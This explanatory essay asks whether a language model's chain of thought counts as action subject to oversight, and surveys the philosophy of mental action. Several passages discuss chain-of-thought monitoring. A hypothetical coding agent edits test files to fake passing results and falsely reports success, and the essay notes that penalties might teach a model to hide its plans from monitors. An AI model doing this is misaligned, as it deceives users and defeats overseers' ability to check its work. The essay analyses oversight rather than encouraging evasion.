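# Treating a Model's Internal Reasoning as Actions Subject to Oversight

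## What is a model's internal reasoning, and what would it mean to oversee it?

An AI model's internal reasoning is what goes on in the model between receiving a request and answering it, or between one step of a task and the next. In current language models, some of this reasoning is text that the model writes to itself before it replies. The rest is numerical computation that nobody normally reads. Developers and government testers already search the text for signs of misbehaviour. Some of them might go further and apply rules to the reasoning itself, as they do to outward conduct. That proposal raises an old philosophical question about whether thinking is something we do or something that happens in us.

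### From tokens to a chain of thought

A language model takes tokens as input and produces tokens as output. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rulebook for its models, defines a token as an atomic unit of text or other data, such as a word or a piece of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The software running the model draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. The probability of a whole output is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given all the tokens before it. The model generates every output this way, whether it is a poem, a proof or a command to delete a file.

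Each round is a very large calculation. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple units with connections of varying strength between them. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image network, in which the first layers may pick out edges and simple shapes and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. The strengths of the connections are the network's weights, which stay the same while the model is in use. Its activations are the numbers that the units take on for a particular input, and they change with every token. In pre-training, developers run the network over an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not reliably work through a problem before answering.

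A chain of thought is the text a model writes to itself before its answer or its next step. Wei and colleagues showed in 2022, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, that large models did better on arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic problems when the prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. This is partly because of how the network is built. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves upward through a fixed number of layers in each round. Information from a late layer can return to an early one only through a token, which the model writes at the end of one round and reads at the start of the next. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the text at some point. The text serves as working memory, much as paper does for someone doing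 long multiplication.

Bengio and colleagues use a riddle to show the difference between models with and without a chain of thought. The riddle describes something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until somebody grinds it, and stays dry until it drowns. A model without a chain of thought immediately answers that it is a sugar cube, then has to explain away the cube's white color. A reasoning model goes through the clues one by one, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on coffee beans.

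### Training with a reward

Developers first used prompting to get models to reason, and now train them to reason at length with reinforcement learning. The model produces an output, some procedure gives the output a number (the reward), and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward outputs more probable and low-reward ones less probable.

The score can come from people's preferences between answers. For reasoning, developers favour tasks where a program can check the result. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists exact answer checkers, compilers, proof checkers and unit tests (short programs that run a piece of code and check whether it does what it should). A second model can also judge the result, alone or alongside such a program. During training, the model makes several attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought, the checker scores them, and the algorithm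 makes the successful ones more likely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, applied reinforcement learning to a base model this way, which strengthened effective patterns of reasoning with less need for human demonstrations.

*Native Reasoning Models* (2026) splits the model's output *o* into a reasoning trace *z* and an answer *y*, so that *o* = (*z*, *y*). Training maximises the expected reward *R*(*x*, *o*) for a question *x*. If *R* depends only on whether *y* is correct, the algorithm reinforces any *z* that leads to a correct *y*. A sound derivation, a lucky guess and a trick that exploits a flaw in the checker all earn the same reward.

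Korbak and colleagues point out that such training treats the chain of thought, *z*, much like the activations. It scores neither directly and changes each only through its contribution to the answer. A reasoning model's chain of thought therefore doesn't have to look helpful and harmless to earn reward, as an ordinary chatbot's reply does. It can contain things that training would penalise in the reply, including an intent to misbehave, which accounts for much of the interest in reading it.

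### Where the reasoning happens

The written text is the accessible part of a model's reasoning, though the public does not always see it. OpenAI's Model Spec allows for a hidden chain-of-thought message, which users and developers see only as a summary, if at all. OpenAI's stated reasons are competition and the possibility that the text may contain "reasoning about potential answers that might violate Model Spec policies".

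Unwritten reasoning is computation inside the network that contributes to an answer but never appears as text. In one example from Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. They found activations that represented Dallas being in Texas, followed by others that represented Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas pattern with the one for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. So the intermediate step helped produce the answer, although the model never wrote it down. However, even on short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the total computation, and a person needed some hours to analyse a few dozen words.

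Reasoning often also includes search, which means generating and comparing candidate plans or answers before settling on one. Internal search can take place in text, as with the pencil, the beans and the candle, or in unwritten computation. Anthropic's researchers, who had set out to show that the same model did not plan ahead, gave it the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". They found that activations for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were present before the model began the second line. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed.

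The amount of reasoning a model can do without writing it down varies. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reports that reasoning without a chain of thought improves as base models get better at predicting text, and with some architecture changes. The OpenAI team expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. An overseer who reads only the text is relying on the model to keep doing the same share of its reasoning in writing, and that share may change.

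### What oversight can mean

People who talk about overseeing a model's reasoning may mean quite different things, and using the same word for all of them makes the differences easy to underestimate.

The mildest form of oversight is monitoring, which means reading a model's reasoning or actions to detect misbehaviour, without using the verdict in training. There is too much for humans to read most of it, and *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another. The monitor can look at the agent's commands and outputs, its chain of thought, or both (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, 2026). How well this can work for a given system is called its monitorability, which UK AISI's primer *The monitorability of frontier AI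 systems* (2026) defines as the degree to which we can tell what a system is doing and whether it is functioning as intended.

Monitoring a model's reasoning has an effect only if somebody acts on what the monitor finds, usually by stopping the system. Korbak and colleagues list the options once a monitor has flagged a response: block it, replace it with a safer action, or review it in more depth. Reasoning is valuable here because it comes before the action. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, stresses that a monitor can identify harmful intent or flawed reasoning before the system acts on it. These interventions don't change the model's weights, so the same model may produce the same reasoning again.

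Grading the reasoning means making the training reward depend on what the chain of thought says, which alters the weights that produce future chains of thought. Developers might reward short reasoning or valid steps, or penalise offensive language or any mention of cheating. But text trained to score well with a grader is weaker evidence of what drives the model. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* restates the company's commitment not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. The Frontier Model Forum recommends a similar norm, all else equal, against training chains of thought to "look nice", but allows that rewarding the steps of reasoning may turn out to be the right approach even if the text becomes less informative.

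Finally, oversight can mean setting rules. OpenAI's rulebook ranks its instructions by authority. Root rules are at the top, and neither users nor the businesses that build on the model can override them. Guidelines are at the bottom and give way to context. If a user asks for an answer in the style of a realistic pirate, for example, the guideline against swearing no longer applies, even if nobody says so. Most of these rules concern what the model tells people and does for them. A developer could write similar rules for reasoning, such as one that forbids the model from working out how to deceive its user. Such a rule would still need to be enforced through the activities just described. A monitor could detect breaches, a block could stop what follows from them, or a grade in training could make them rarer.

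### A coding agent and three failing tests

A coding agent is a language model equipped with tools, which are programs it can call by writing messages to them. Each program's output is added to the conversation, and the model continues from there. In a hypothetical case, a company gives the agent software that fails three tests and asks it to make them pass. The agent reads the files, attempts a repair and runs the tests again, but they still fail. It then writes in its chain of thought that it could fake the result by editing the test file so that the tests pass whatever the software does.

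The story can now go two ways. In one, the next lines return to the software, the agent finds and fixes a mistake in how it handles dates, and the tests pass as a result. In the other, the agent edits the test file and tells the user that everything works. The second is plausible. Korbak and colleagues cite cases in which models exploited flaws in their reward and wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning. Training experiments on this sort of reward hacking (getting a high reward by a route the designers did not want) have since become central evidence about oversight.

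If an overseer objects to the thought itself, the sentence in which the possibility of faking first appears, the objection also applies to the honest agent, because that sentence is the same in both versions. It would also apply to an agent whose job was to find out how someone might cheat the tests.

The overseer might wait until the agent writes a plan that settles which file to change and how to keep the change out of the summary for the user. A plan is better evidence of what the agent will do, and the honest agent in the example never writes one. But an agent could still write a complete plan and then decide not to carry it out.

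The decision is the hardest point to find, though it seems like the natural place to draw the line. Sometimes the text states it, as in "I'll change the tests". At other times the reasoning lists both options, and the command that edits the file comes immediately after. If the agent decided anything in that case, it did so in unwritten computation, which a monitor of the text cannot observe.

That leaves the actions themselves, which here are the edit and the false report. An overseer who objects only to these needs no opinion about reasoning. But the objection may come too late, since some tool calls have effects that are difficult or impossible to reverse, as OpenAI's rulebook warns. The overseer may also misjudge the edit. Programmers edit test files for good reasons, most often because the test itself is wrong, and it can be hard to tell a correction from a fraud by looking at the edit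 alone. The chain of thought may be the best evidence of which it was, so even an overseer who would punish only actions has a reason to read it.

The same network also produces both the agent's reasoning and its actions, token by token, with the same weights. The sentence about faking the tests goes back into the model's own input, while the edit command goes to a program that changes files. It is debatable whether this difference in where the output goes matters as much as the difference between mind and body, which seems to separate thinking from doing in a person.

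### Three questions to keep apart

One question is whether the agent's reasoning counts as action. When the sentence about faking the tests appeared, the agent may have done something, or the sentence may merely have occurred, as a tune comes into someone's head. Philosophers have proposed tests to distinguish raising your arm from your arm going up, and some have applied them to the mind. A separate question is whether such reasoning should be subject to rules, and a third is whether enforcing those rules leads the agent to fake fewer tests.

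If writing the sentence was something the agent did, it could still fall outside what an overseer should regulate. People do many things that no rule governs, and considering a bad option may be part of choosing well. If writing the sentence wasn't an action, a developer could still want limits on what a network computes, for the same kind of reasons that safety codes limit the pressure in a boiler, which performs no actions. That would be a different kind of rule, one that sets a tolerance for a mechanism and places blame for exceeding it on the people who built or ran it.

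A good rule can still be enforced badly. Suppose everyone agrees that the agent should not plan to fake tests, and the developer lowers the reward whenever such a plan appears in the text. The agent might stop faking tests, or it might keep faking them and leave the plan out of the text. No theory of action predicts which will happen, so the developer can only find out by experiment. The rule may still be right if the penalty fails, and the developer can try to uphold it by blocking the edit instead. Even a penalty that works doesn't show that the rule was worth having, because it may also have stopped the honest agent from mentioning a loophole in passing, and the developer could have learned from that mention that the tests were easy to cheat.

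The distinctions matter because people can agree on a policy for different reasons. One person may want to leave chains of thought ungraded because she thinks thoughts should not be subject to rules. Another may want the same because grading makes chains of thought unreliable as evidence, which is the Frontier Model Forum's reason. If someone found a way to grade them without making them unreliable, only the first person would still object.

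## When does a mental event count as an action?

Whether an agent's reasoning counts as action depends on what an action is, a question philosophers have mostly studied through bodily movement. Kicking a ball is something you do, whereas your leg swinging when a doctor taps your knee is something that happens to you, even though the leg may move in much the same way. There seems to be a similar distinction among mental events. In *Mental Action*, Antonia Peacocke lists adding 67 and 78, recalling your last birthday party and deciding to go to the park among the things people can do intentionally. Feeling a tickle in your throat, forgetting to do the dishes and "hearing" the same song over and over tend to happen without your doing anything.

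To count as an action, a mental event must also be something the whole person does. Your visual system constantly combines separate features into a single object, but you don't control this and may not know it happens. Peacocke calls such processes "mental activity" and reserves the term "mental action" for what a thinker does with the mind.

### The standard account

Most recent work on action goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both start from the view that intentional action is the more basic notion and that we should use it to explain action in general. Davidson added a causal theory of action. On the standard story, as Hornsby's *Basic Activity* describes it, actions are events that states of mind cause and that in turn cause other events. On this account, your leg's movement is a kick because your intention to kick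 caused it.

An event can be intentional in only some respects. In Davidson's example, a man turns on the lights at home, which alerts a prowler he doesn't know is there. He turned on the lights intentionally but did not intentionally alert the prowler, although he did both with one movement. Davidson also saw that the intention has to cause the event in the right way. A climber intends to drop his partner, and the intention makes him so nervous that he loses his grip on the rope. His intention caused what he intended, but he didn't drop his partner intentionally. There is no agreed account of what the right way is.

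Suppose it occurs to you that the sun is shining. Upton and Brent (2018) point out in *Meditation and the scope of mental action* that, on the standard account, this was an action only if you intended to think that very thought. But to intend that, you would already need to have the thought. Boyle (2010), in *Mental Actions*, a review of an essay collection with the same title, explains the difficulty by contrast with bodily action, where there is a gap between setting an aim and carrying it out. Thinking seems to leave no room for such a gap.

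### Strawson's argument

In *Mental ballistics*, Galen Strawson (2003) used this difficulty to make a general argument that most supposed mental actions are not actions. He begins with ordinary thoughts that seem simply to turn up. For example, when he wants some coffee, he wonders where the filter papers are, and when he knows he has to go to Charing Cross, he finds himself thinking about the best way to travel.

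Seli (2017) remarks in *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* that these are easy cases, since few people would feel that they had produced such thoughts. Strawson's real target is deliberate thinking. He grants that we act when we set our minds to a problem, concentrate, or clear our heads to make room for ideas. He calls these efforts catalytic, and thinks that after making them we wait for something to come.

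He argues that we cannot choose a particular thought before it has first come to us. Suppose someone decides to think something, without yet knowing what, and then thinks that swifts spend their lives in the air. She chose to think something, but she did not choose to think about swifts. To choose that, she would have needed to have the thought already in mind as a candidate, so it must have first come to her earlier, without her choosing it.

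Imagining seems more controllable, because we can decide what to imagine. Strawson's example is a person who sets out to imagine a spangled pink elephant. If the image fits that description, he is willing to say that she produced it intentionally. But she controls only the description, and he calls the rest "mental ballistics" because it follows its own course, like something already launched. He compares the arrival of a thought to falling after jumping off a wall, to a dart entering the board, and to the growth of trees one has planted.

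Strawson treats judgement and choice the same way. On his view, we can focus on the reasons for and against a course of action, but the step from those reasons to a choice is a "distinctively rational reflex", a phrase quoted in Wu's *Mental Action and the Threat of Automaticity*. Yair Levy notes in *What Is 'Mental Action'?* that Strawson allows a few exceptions and counts some decisions as acts, for instance when we just pick one of two options because no reason favours either. Strawson regards the rest of our thoughts as no less our own, even though they aren't actions.

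### Replies to Strawson

Seli questions Strawson's evidence, which is partly how thinking feels to him. In an experiment by Daniel Wegner and Thalia Wheatley, two people together moved a cursor around a screen of about 50 objects. One of them was secretly working with the experimenters and sometimes forced the cursor to stop on a particular object. The other heard the object's name over headphones 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the forced stop, or one second after it. The closer the name came before the stop, the more strongly people rated the stop as intended. Seli infers that beliefs can alter the feeling of agency, so Strawson's sense of merely waiting for thoughts may be a product of his theory. Moving a cursor is very different from thinking, however, which weakens this inference. The experiment also counts against Strawson's opponents, because if a well-timed word can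 make people feel they caused something, that feeling is poor evidence that they did. The argument therefore has to rest on what we control rather than on how thinking feels.

Strawson says that we lack intentional control over the thoughts that arrive, and Seli considers what this could mean. It might mean that our intention only describes the thought we want and does not help cause it, but Strawson himself grants that our efforts help to cause our thoughts. It might also mean that we don't know in advance exactly what we will think. That is true, but it would be strange to require such knowledge for intentional control. Someone dividing 288 by 12 doesn't know that she wants to think "24", and if she did, she wouldn't need to calculate.

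Strawson most plausibly means that we can bring a thought about only indirectly, by doing something else. Seli agrees that we can't do it directly, but denies that this disqualifies thinking as action. Strawson acknowledges that when you raise your arm, nerves and muscles carry out the movement on their own once it has begun. If nothing we do through such a process counts as an action, very few bodily movements are actions either.

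Strawson's standard leaves out non-basic actions, which we perform by doing something else, as we cook dinner by chopping and frying. A basic action is one we perform without doing anything else in order to perform it. Upton and Brent, drawing on Anscombe, argue that if you jump off a wall meaning to reach the ground, falling to the ground is part of what you intentionally did. Strawson comes close to conceding the point when he suggests that people's only mistake may be to treat the arrival of a thought as a basic action.

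Alfred Mele replies by separating trying to do something from trying to bring it about that one does it. Perhaps nobody can, strictly speaking, try to think of seven animals whose names begin with "g", but you can try to bring it about that you think of seven, and you can succeed. You keep your attention on the task and silently count the names that fit, leaving out "horse" if it comes to mind, until you have seven. Seli cites another example from Mele, in which he tries to remember what he had for dinner on a certain day by asking himself what else he did that day.

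Mele's distinction is compatible with the convincing part of Strawson's argument. You did not select "goat" from a list of candidates, and its coming to mind may not be an action of yours. But bringing it about that you thought of seven animals was an action, just as hitting the board is something the dart player does, even though the dart's entry into the board is not. Strawson can still insist that your contribution ended before each name appeared. To be consistent, he would also have to say that the dart player's contribution ended before the dart hit the board, but we ordinarily say that people do the things they successfully set out to bring about.

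Andrei Buckareff also argued that Strawson's view is too restrictive, in a 2005 paper that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists among the key works on the subject. Upton and Brent quote his suggestion that we exercise control over belief through the mental action of accepting a proposition. If that is right, an idea may come to you unbidden, but accepting or rejecting it afterwards is something you do.

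### Settling a question

Mele treats thinking as producing results in one's own mind. Pamela Hieronymi argues that we also control our minds in another, more fundamental way. In *Controlling Attitudes* (2004), she asks why we can't believe something simply by deciding to. Suppose your life depends on testifying convincingly that the butler is innocent, but you are a terrible liar and you don't believe he is innocent. You have an excellent reason for wanting to believe it. But if you find that reason convincing, you come to believe that it would be good to believe him innocent, which is different from believing that he is innocent.

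Bernard Williams argued that we cannot believe at will because beliefs aim at truth, so nobody could regard something she had acquired regardless of its truth as a belief. Jonathan Bennett answered with the imaginary Credamites, who can will themselves to believe something and then forget that they did so. Hieronymi accepts this counterexample to Williams's argument but offers a different argument for the same conclusion. In her view, every reason bears on some question, and anyone who finds the reason convincing thereby answers that question and forms the corresponding attitude. Evidence about the butler bears on whether he is innocent. If your life depends on believing that he is, the danger bears only on whether the belief would be useful, and willpower cannot change that. Even the Credamites can only produce the belief they want by acting on themselves, very quickly.

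We have two kinds of control over a belief. Evaluative control is the control we have by settling the question that the belief answers. Suppose you believe that the drive to the airport takes 45 minutes, then learn that you will be travelling in rush hour. You reconsider, and your belief changes. You don't have to do anything else, because reaching a new answer and having a new belief are the same thing. Managerial control is the control we have over a thing, including our own mind, by acting on it to change it. If you want to believe that the lights in your office are on, you can flip the switch.

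The two often work together. Someone who can't sleep because she is worried about friends driving home through a storm may phone them. Her wish to sleep is a reason to call, but she gets a reason to believe they are safe only when they answer.

Hieronymi shows that intentions, like beliefs, can't be formed just because they would be useful to have. If you think an intention to retaliate would deter an enemy, but you see no reason to actually retaliate, you can't form the intention just for its deterrent effect. You could give yourself a reason by rigging your bombs to explode on your own soil unless you launched them at an attacker, but then you would be managing yourself rather than forming the intention at will. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to apply the standard account of action to everything active in the mind, because that account defines an action by the intention behind it,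 and we don't form intentions at will.

Boyle's broader lesson from Hieronymi and other contributors to the collection is that producing an effect according to an aim may be only one way of being active. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that whatever doesn't fit that pattern merely happens to us.

### Responsibility without voluntariness

People criticise each other's beliefs as careless or spiteful all the time, though it may seem unfair to hold anyone responsible for a belief if we can't believe at will. In *Responsibility for Believing*, Hieronymi (2008) rejects the assumption that we are responsible only for what is voluntary. She calls an activity voluntary if we can do it by deciding to do it, for any reason we take to show it worth doing. We can rearrange the furniture this way, whether to save space or to annoy someone, but we can't believe something this way.

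Hieronymi uses answerability instead. You are answerable for something if others can rightly ask you for your reasons for it. The idea comes from Anscombe, who noticed that the question "Why are you doing that?" still applies when the reply is "No particular reason", just as "How much money is in your pocket?" still applies when the reply is "None". It doesn't apply if you didn't know you were doing the thing. Hieronymi explains this by saying that a request for reasons presupposes that the person has settled a question. Someone who acts intentionally has settled whether to act, and someone who believes something has settled whether it is true.

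Hieronymi applies this account to blame. A person's answers to the questions they have settled make up their view of what is true and what matters, and we judge this view when we judge them morally. A mess in the kitchen counts against someone only if it reveals something about that view, usually because they made the mess intentionally or knew that what they were doing would cause it. Beliefs need no such link, because they are part of the view itself. In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2013) therefore denies that we are responsible because we can step back, inspect our thoughts and adjust them. She argues that this picture wrongly models our control over our minds on our control over ordinary objects.

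Thomas Pink, another contributor to the collection that Boyle reviews, objects that basing responsibility on our capacity to respond to reasons would make us responsible for too much, including our beliefs, desires and emotions. He thinks we are plainly not responsible for these in the way we are for our actions. Part of the disagreement may be about what "responsible" means. Hieronymi is concerned with whether someone is open to assessment, resentment or blame, and explicitly sets punishment aside. One could agree with her that people are answerable for a spiteful belief, and still agree with Pink that they aren't answerable for it in the way they would be for a spiteful act.

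Seli warns against theories that shrink our agency, because agency and responsibility are connected. If Hieronymi is right, the connection is looser than Seli suggests. People would have to answer for their judgements even if Strawson is correct that judgements are not actions. It would also be hard to hold a passing thought against someone, whether or not she prompted it, because she has settled nothing by having it.

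### Acting on an idea of what to think

Peacocke holds that mental actions are intentional actions in the ordinary sense. On her account, people act intentionally when they have an idea of doing a certain kind of thing and use that idea to guide what happens. She calls this idea the controlling representation. For example, someone who recites the pledge of allegiance in her imagination goes through the words in order and corrects herself if she strays from them. Her intention also sets a standard of success that she imposes on herself, which is to reach the end having kept to the words.

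This helps with the problem of having to know a thought in advance in order to intend it. In Mad Libs, a party game in which players fill the gaps in a story, a player needs an adjective. A few nouns come to mind, but she keeps going until she thinks of "squishy". She intentionally thought of an adjective, much as Davidson's man intentionally turned on the lights, even though she never intended to think of "squishy" in particular. Strawson's argument shows only that she could not have aimed at that word before she had it.

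Peacocke does not accept the causal theory of action. She sees no clear way for it to exclude cases like that of the climber whose intention caused his partner's fall. She also does not think cause and effect can account for the standard of success, though she admits she has not fully defended this.

### Mental and bodily acts, or covert and overt ones?

All of this assumes that mental acts form a distinct class, which Levy doubts. Bodily acts involve movements of the body, but so do mental acts if mental events are physical events in the brain. We can't define bodily acts as those that move the limbs, because sticking out your tongue is also a bodily act. We can't define them as those that use muscles either, because looking at a rooftop when someone points to it is an act of attention that uses the eye muscles.

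Many acts also seem to be both mental and bodily. Someone planning a route from Bilbao to San Sebastián on a map might draw the first stretch, see that it bypasses a quaint little town, and redraw it, which brings other places within reach. Each mark prompts the next thought, so Levy finds it artificial to divide the activity into planning in the head and recording by the hand. Even if someone found a way to divide them, he thinks it would matter little, just as we don't treat writing with the left hand and writing with the right as different kinds of action.

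He uses this against Strawson. When you multiply two numbers on paper, digits spring to mind exactly as they do when you multiply in your head. If this means you aren't acting when you multiply in your head, you aren't acting when you use paper either. Stopping your hand lets you control whether you go on calculating, but you have that control in your head too, since you can turn to something else. So anyone who regards the written calculation as an action has good reason to regard the silent one as an action too.

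Levy suggests that a better distinction may be between covert and overt acts. Roughly, an act is overt if a suitably placed observer could see what the person is doing, and covert if not. This doesn't match the distinction between mind and body, because a bodily act can be covert. Suppose Donald saws planks and hammers them together in his garden. An onlooker would think he is building a boat, but he is making something that only looks like a boat, to torment a neighbour who longs for one. The boundary could also shift, since brain scanning may one day show an observer what a silent thinker is doing. Levy leaves these difficulties open, but on his proposal hidden acts are as much acts as visible ones, and differ in what other people can find out about them.

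### Four tests

This debate has produced four tests, and philosophers differ on which they use. The most widely accepted is whether the person intended to do the thing, or at least tried to. Davidson, Mele and Antonia Peacocke all require an intention, though they disagree about whether being caused by an intention is enough to make an event an action. Christopher Peacocke holds that trying is what mental and bodily actions have in common. Strawson can accept the test too, if it counts only the trying as action and not the thought that follows. If Hieronymi is right, believing fails the test, because one can intend to bring about a belief but not to believe.

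Guidance is a stricter requirement, since someone can start a train of thought and then lose control of it. Philosophy Talk's *Thinking and Mental Action* contrasts a person solving a crossword clue, who brings her attention back to the clue if it drifts, with someone whose mind is wandering. Antonia Peacocke and Joëlle Proust both make guidance central. Brian O'Shaughnessy and Lucy O'Brien deny that an action needs a separate mental state to guide it. The Brains Blog's *Mental actions* goes further and counts mind-wandering as active, like strolling aimlessly around an unfamiliar city.

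Levy's comparison of the two calculations suggests asking whether the person can stop. This test is easy to apply because it doesn't require knowing what she had in mind beforehand, but it is the weakest of the four. You may be able to stop hiccups by holding your breath, or get rid of a tune by humming another, though neither the hiccups nor the tune was something you did. Being able to stop a process shows that you have managerial control over whether it continues, and you may also have that control over things that merely happen to you.

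The remaining test is whether it makes sense to ask the person for her reasons. Anscombe introduced this question for intentional action, and Hieronymi extends it to beliefs and intentions. Kearl (2023) likewise defends a kind of control over belief, without which there would be no inferences. Beliefs pass this test but fail the test of intention, so someone who reserves the word "action" for what we do at will should treat it as a test of responsibility instead. Pink would object even to that, since he thinks a capacity to respond to reasons is not enough to make us morally responsible.

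## Do attending, imagining and reasoning pass the tests?

Attending, imagining and reasoning can each be deliberate or seem to happen by themselves. You can listen for the doorbell, but a loud bang gets your attention whether you like it or not. So we have to ask whether a particular episode, or sometimes part of one, is an action.

### Attending

Wayne Wu thinks every action takes one path from one of many possible inputs to one of many possible responses. If you are looking for your keys on a cluttered table, for example, you can see many things at once and could do many things with each of them. Wu calls this the Many-Many Problem. He has argued that bodily action would be impossible without it, but for mental action he relies only on the weaker claim that we do in fact face it.

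Wu gives the example of a mathematics student taking an exam. The student has a huge number of propositions in memory and needs one axiom of set theory. After recalling it, she uses it in a proof, though she could instead think about how to format it for a journal article or make up a jingle about it. Wu regards this as an action because the student's intention to solve the exam problem influences both which memory she retrieves and what she does with it. If the jingle had come to her instead, the student would have thought of it as involuntary.

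The student selects the axiom in recalling it, not beforehand, and she needn't be aware of selecting it. When you search a table, all the objects on it are in view, but the student isn't conscious of the axioms she doesn't recall. Wu can therefore agree with Strawson that we don't choose our thoughts from candidates we're conscious of, and still say that retrieving a thought is an action.

William James described attention as the mind taking possession of one of several possible objects or trains of thought. Retrieving a memory for a purpose fits that description, so Wu concludes that every conscious mental action is a form of attention. Wu's *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, a blog post about his later book, extends the idea to action guided by perception, where the mind selects a target to guide its response. Peacocke notes that Sebastian Watzl and Yair Levy also regard attending as the basic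 mental action, involved in all the others.

Watzl understands attention differently, as the ordering of mental life. At a noisy party, your friend's voice is central and the music is peripheral, though you hear both. On this view, attending to the voice means giving it priority over everything else in your mind, whether or not you respond to it. Watzl has objected that accounts like Wu's count too much as attention. If attending simply is selecting something to respond to, the claim that all action involves attention follows almost directly from Wu's view of action, but if attending is giving something priority, the claim needs further evidence.

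Neither account makes all attention an action. When a bang captures your attention, you have selected an input, but your intentions didn't influence the selection. Wu mentions attentional capture as a standard example of an automatic process, and one of its functions is to interrupt what you are doing. If you then keep listening to work out what the noise was, that is an action.

Strawson holds that all we ever do mentally is trigger the arrival of thoughts. Upton and Brent find more variety in directed attention. They describe someone who meditates by focusing on the feeling of her breath on her upper lip. She introduces a focus, maintains it, stays aware of the background, notices when her thoughts drift, shifts her attention back and clears her mind of thoughts. They initially count these as six kinds of mental act, and they reach thirteen by adding other styles of meditation. They concede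 that shifting focus fits Strawson's description. They think maintaining focus probably doesn't, at least for an expert who no longer has to keep renewing it, and that removing a thought probably doesn't either, if the meditator achieves silence rather than replacing one thought with another.

Noticing is the weakest item on Upton and Brent's list. On their own analysis, the meditator sets a standard for her attention and monitors it, and if she does both well, she will automatically notice when it strays. Noticing is then the result of two acts and not an act itself. The rest of the list relies heavily on what meditators report about their own minds. Upton and Brent support it with studies in which meditation training improved people's attention, including how long they could sustain it. These studies are good evidence that sustaining attention is a skill, and so under some control, but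 they don't show how many kinds of act there are.

### Imagining

Suppose you are thinking of moving your sofa, so you picture it under the living room window. You intend to picture this, you can correct the image if the sofa drifts back to its usual place, you can stop, and you can say why you are doing it. Visualising on purpose passes all four tests, so it looks like the clearest mental action. Fabian Dorsch, whom Upton and Brent quote, says that all central cases of imagining consist in voluntary actions.

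An unbidden image is different. If the face of a former colleague suddenly comes to mind, you didn't intend to picture it, you weren't guiding anything, and it makes no sense to ask for your reasons. You may be able to get rid of the image, but that doesn't make it an action, since you may be able to get rid of hiccups too.

Strawson's doubt was about deliberate imagining, where he thought we control only the description of the image. Wu replies that producing what you intended is all the control that action requires. Like Seli, he argues that Strawson's reasoning would cast doubt on bodily action too. He traces the problem to three claims: that much of what we do is automatic, that acting requires control, and that what is automatic is not under our control.

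Wu keeps all three claims but applies "automatic" and "controlled" to features of what a person does, not to the whole event. On his definition, a person's Φ-ing is controlled in respect of Φ if it is her solution to the Many-Many Problem given her intention to Φ, and automatic in respect of Φ otherwise. She is passive only if the event is automatic in respect of everything she could be said to be doing. If you set out to imagine a pink elephant and the one you imagine is facing left and standing on one foot, you controlled imagining a pink elephant, but the pose was automatic. The colleague's face was automatic in every respect.

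This makes the intention decisive, and Wu accepts that intentions may arise automatically. He thinks how an intention arose affects whether the action was free or rational, but not whether it was an action.

### When the mind wanders

A wandering mind may drift from a dull meeting to a beach and then to an unpaid bill. Zachary Irving, in *Mind-wandering is unguided attention* (2016), says that mind-wandering occupies up to half of our waking thoughts. He calls it unguided because, roughly, people whose attention is guided would feel pulled back if something distracted them. Someone checking a tax return would feel this pull, but the daydreamer moves from beach to bill without it. By the same test, someone who keeps returning to an insult she would like to forget is not mind-wandering. Irving also tries to explain why our minds so often wander to our own goals, such as paying the bill, when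 mind-wandering seems purposeless. He answers that a goal can prompt a thought without guiding what comes after it.

Metzinger (2013), in *The myth of cognitive agency*, describes mind-wandering as a loss of mental autonomy, meaning the ability to control the contents of one's mind in a goal-directed way. Drawing on research on mind-wandering and dreams, he estimates that we lack it for roughly two thirds of our conscious lives. In a passage that *Why does the mind wander?* quotes, he says it is crucial that the person could suspend or end what is going on and knows that she could. This is a demanding version of the test of whether someone can stop. A daydreamer can usually stop once she realises she is daydreaming, but until then, like the meditator whose thoughts have drifted, she doesn't know there is anything to stop.

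Sometimes, though, people let their minds wander on purpose, perhaps to rest. Philosophy Talk's *The Power of Thought* points out that the better studies ask about this, and that participants' answers suggest a quite different picture of how much mental agency we have. But people who let their minds wander on purpose still haven't chosen which thoughts follow.

In *Mental actions*, on the Brains Blog, Carruthers argues that a person whose mind is wandering is still active at each turn. He concedes that an episode of mind-wandering usually has no overall goal and so is not an action as a whole, but he regards every component of it as one. Some components are inner speech or the rehearsal of possible actions. Even a change of topic is "action-like", because it results from an unconscious decision to redirect attention. The brain's attention system has unconsciously assessed another thought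 as more relevant to the person's concerns than her current one.

Carruthers uses his comparison with strolling through a strange city again to explain why none of this feels active. The stroller knows that she turned up a street to read a shop sign, whereas someone whose mind wanders to Nebraska can only guess afterwards that an upcoming test on the US states was the reason. He also thinks that in everyday psychology we fail to recognise wondering and remembering as things we do.

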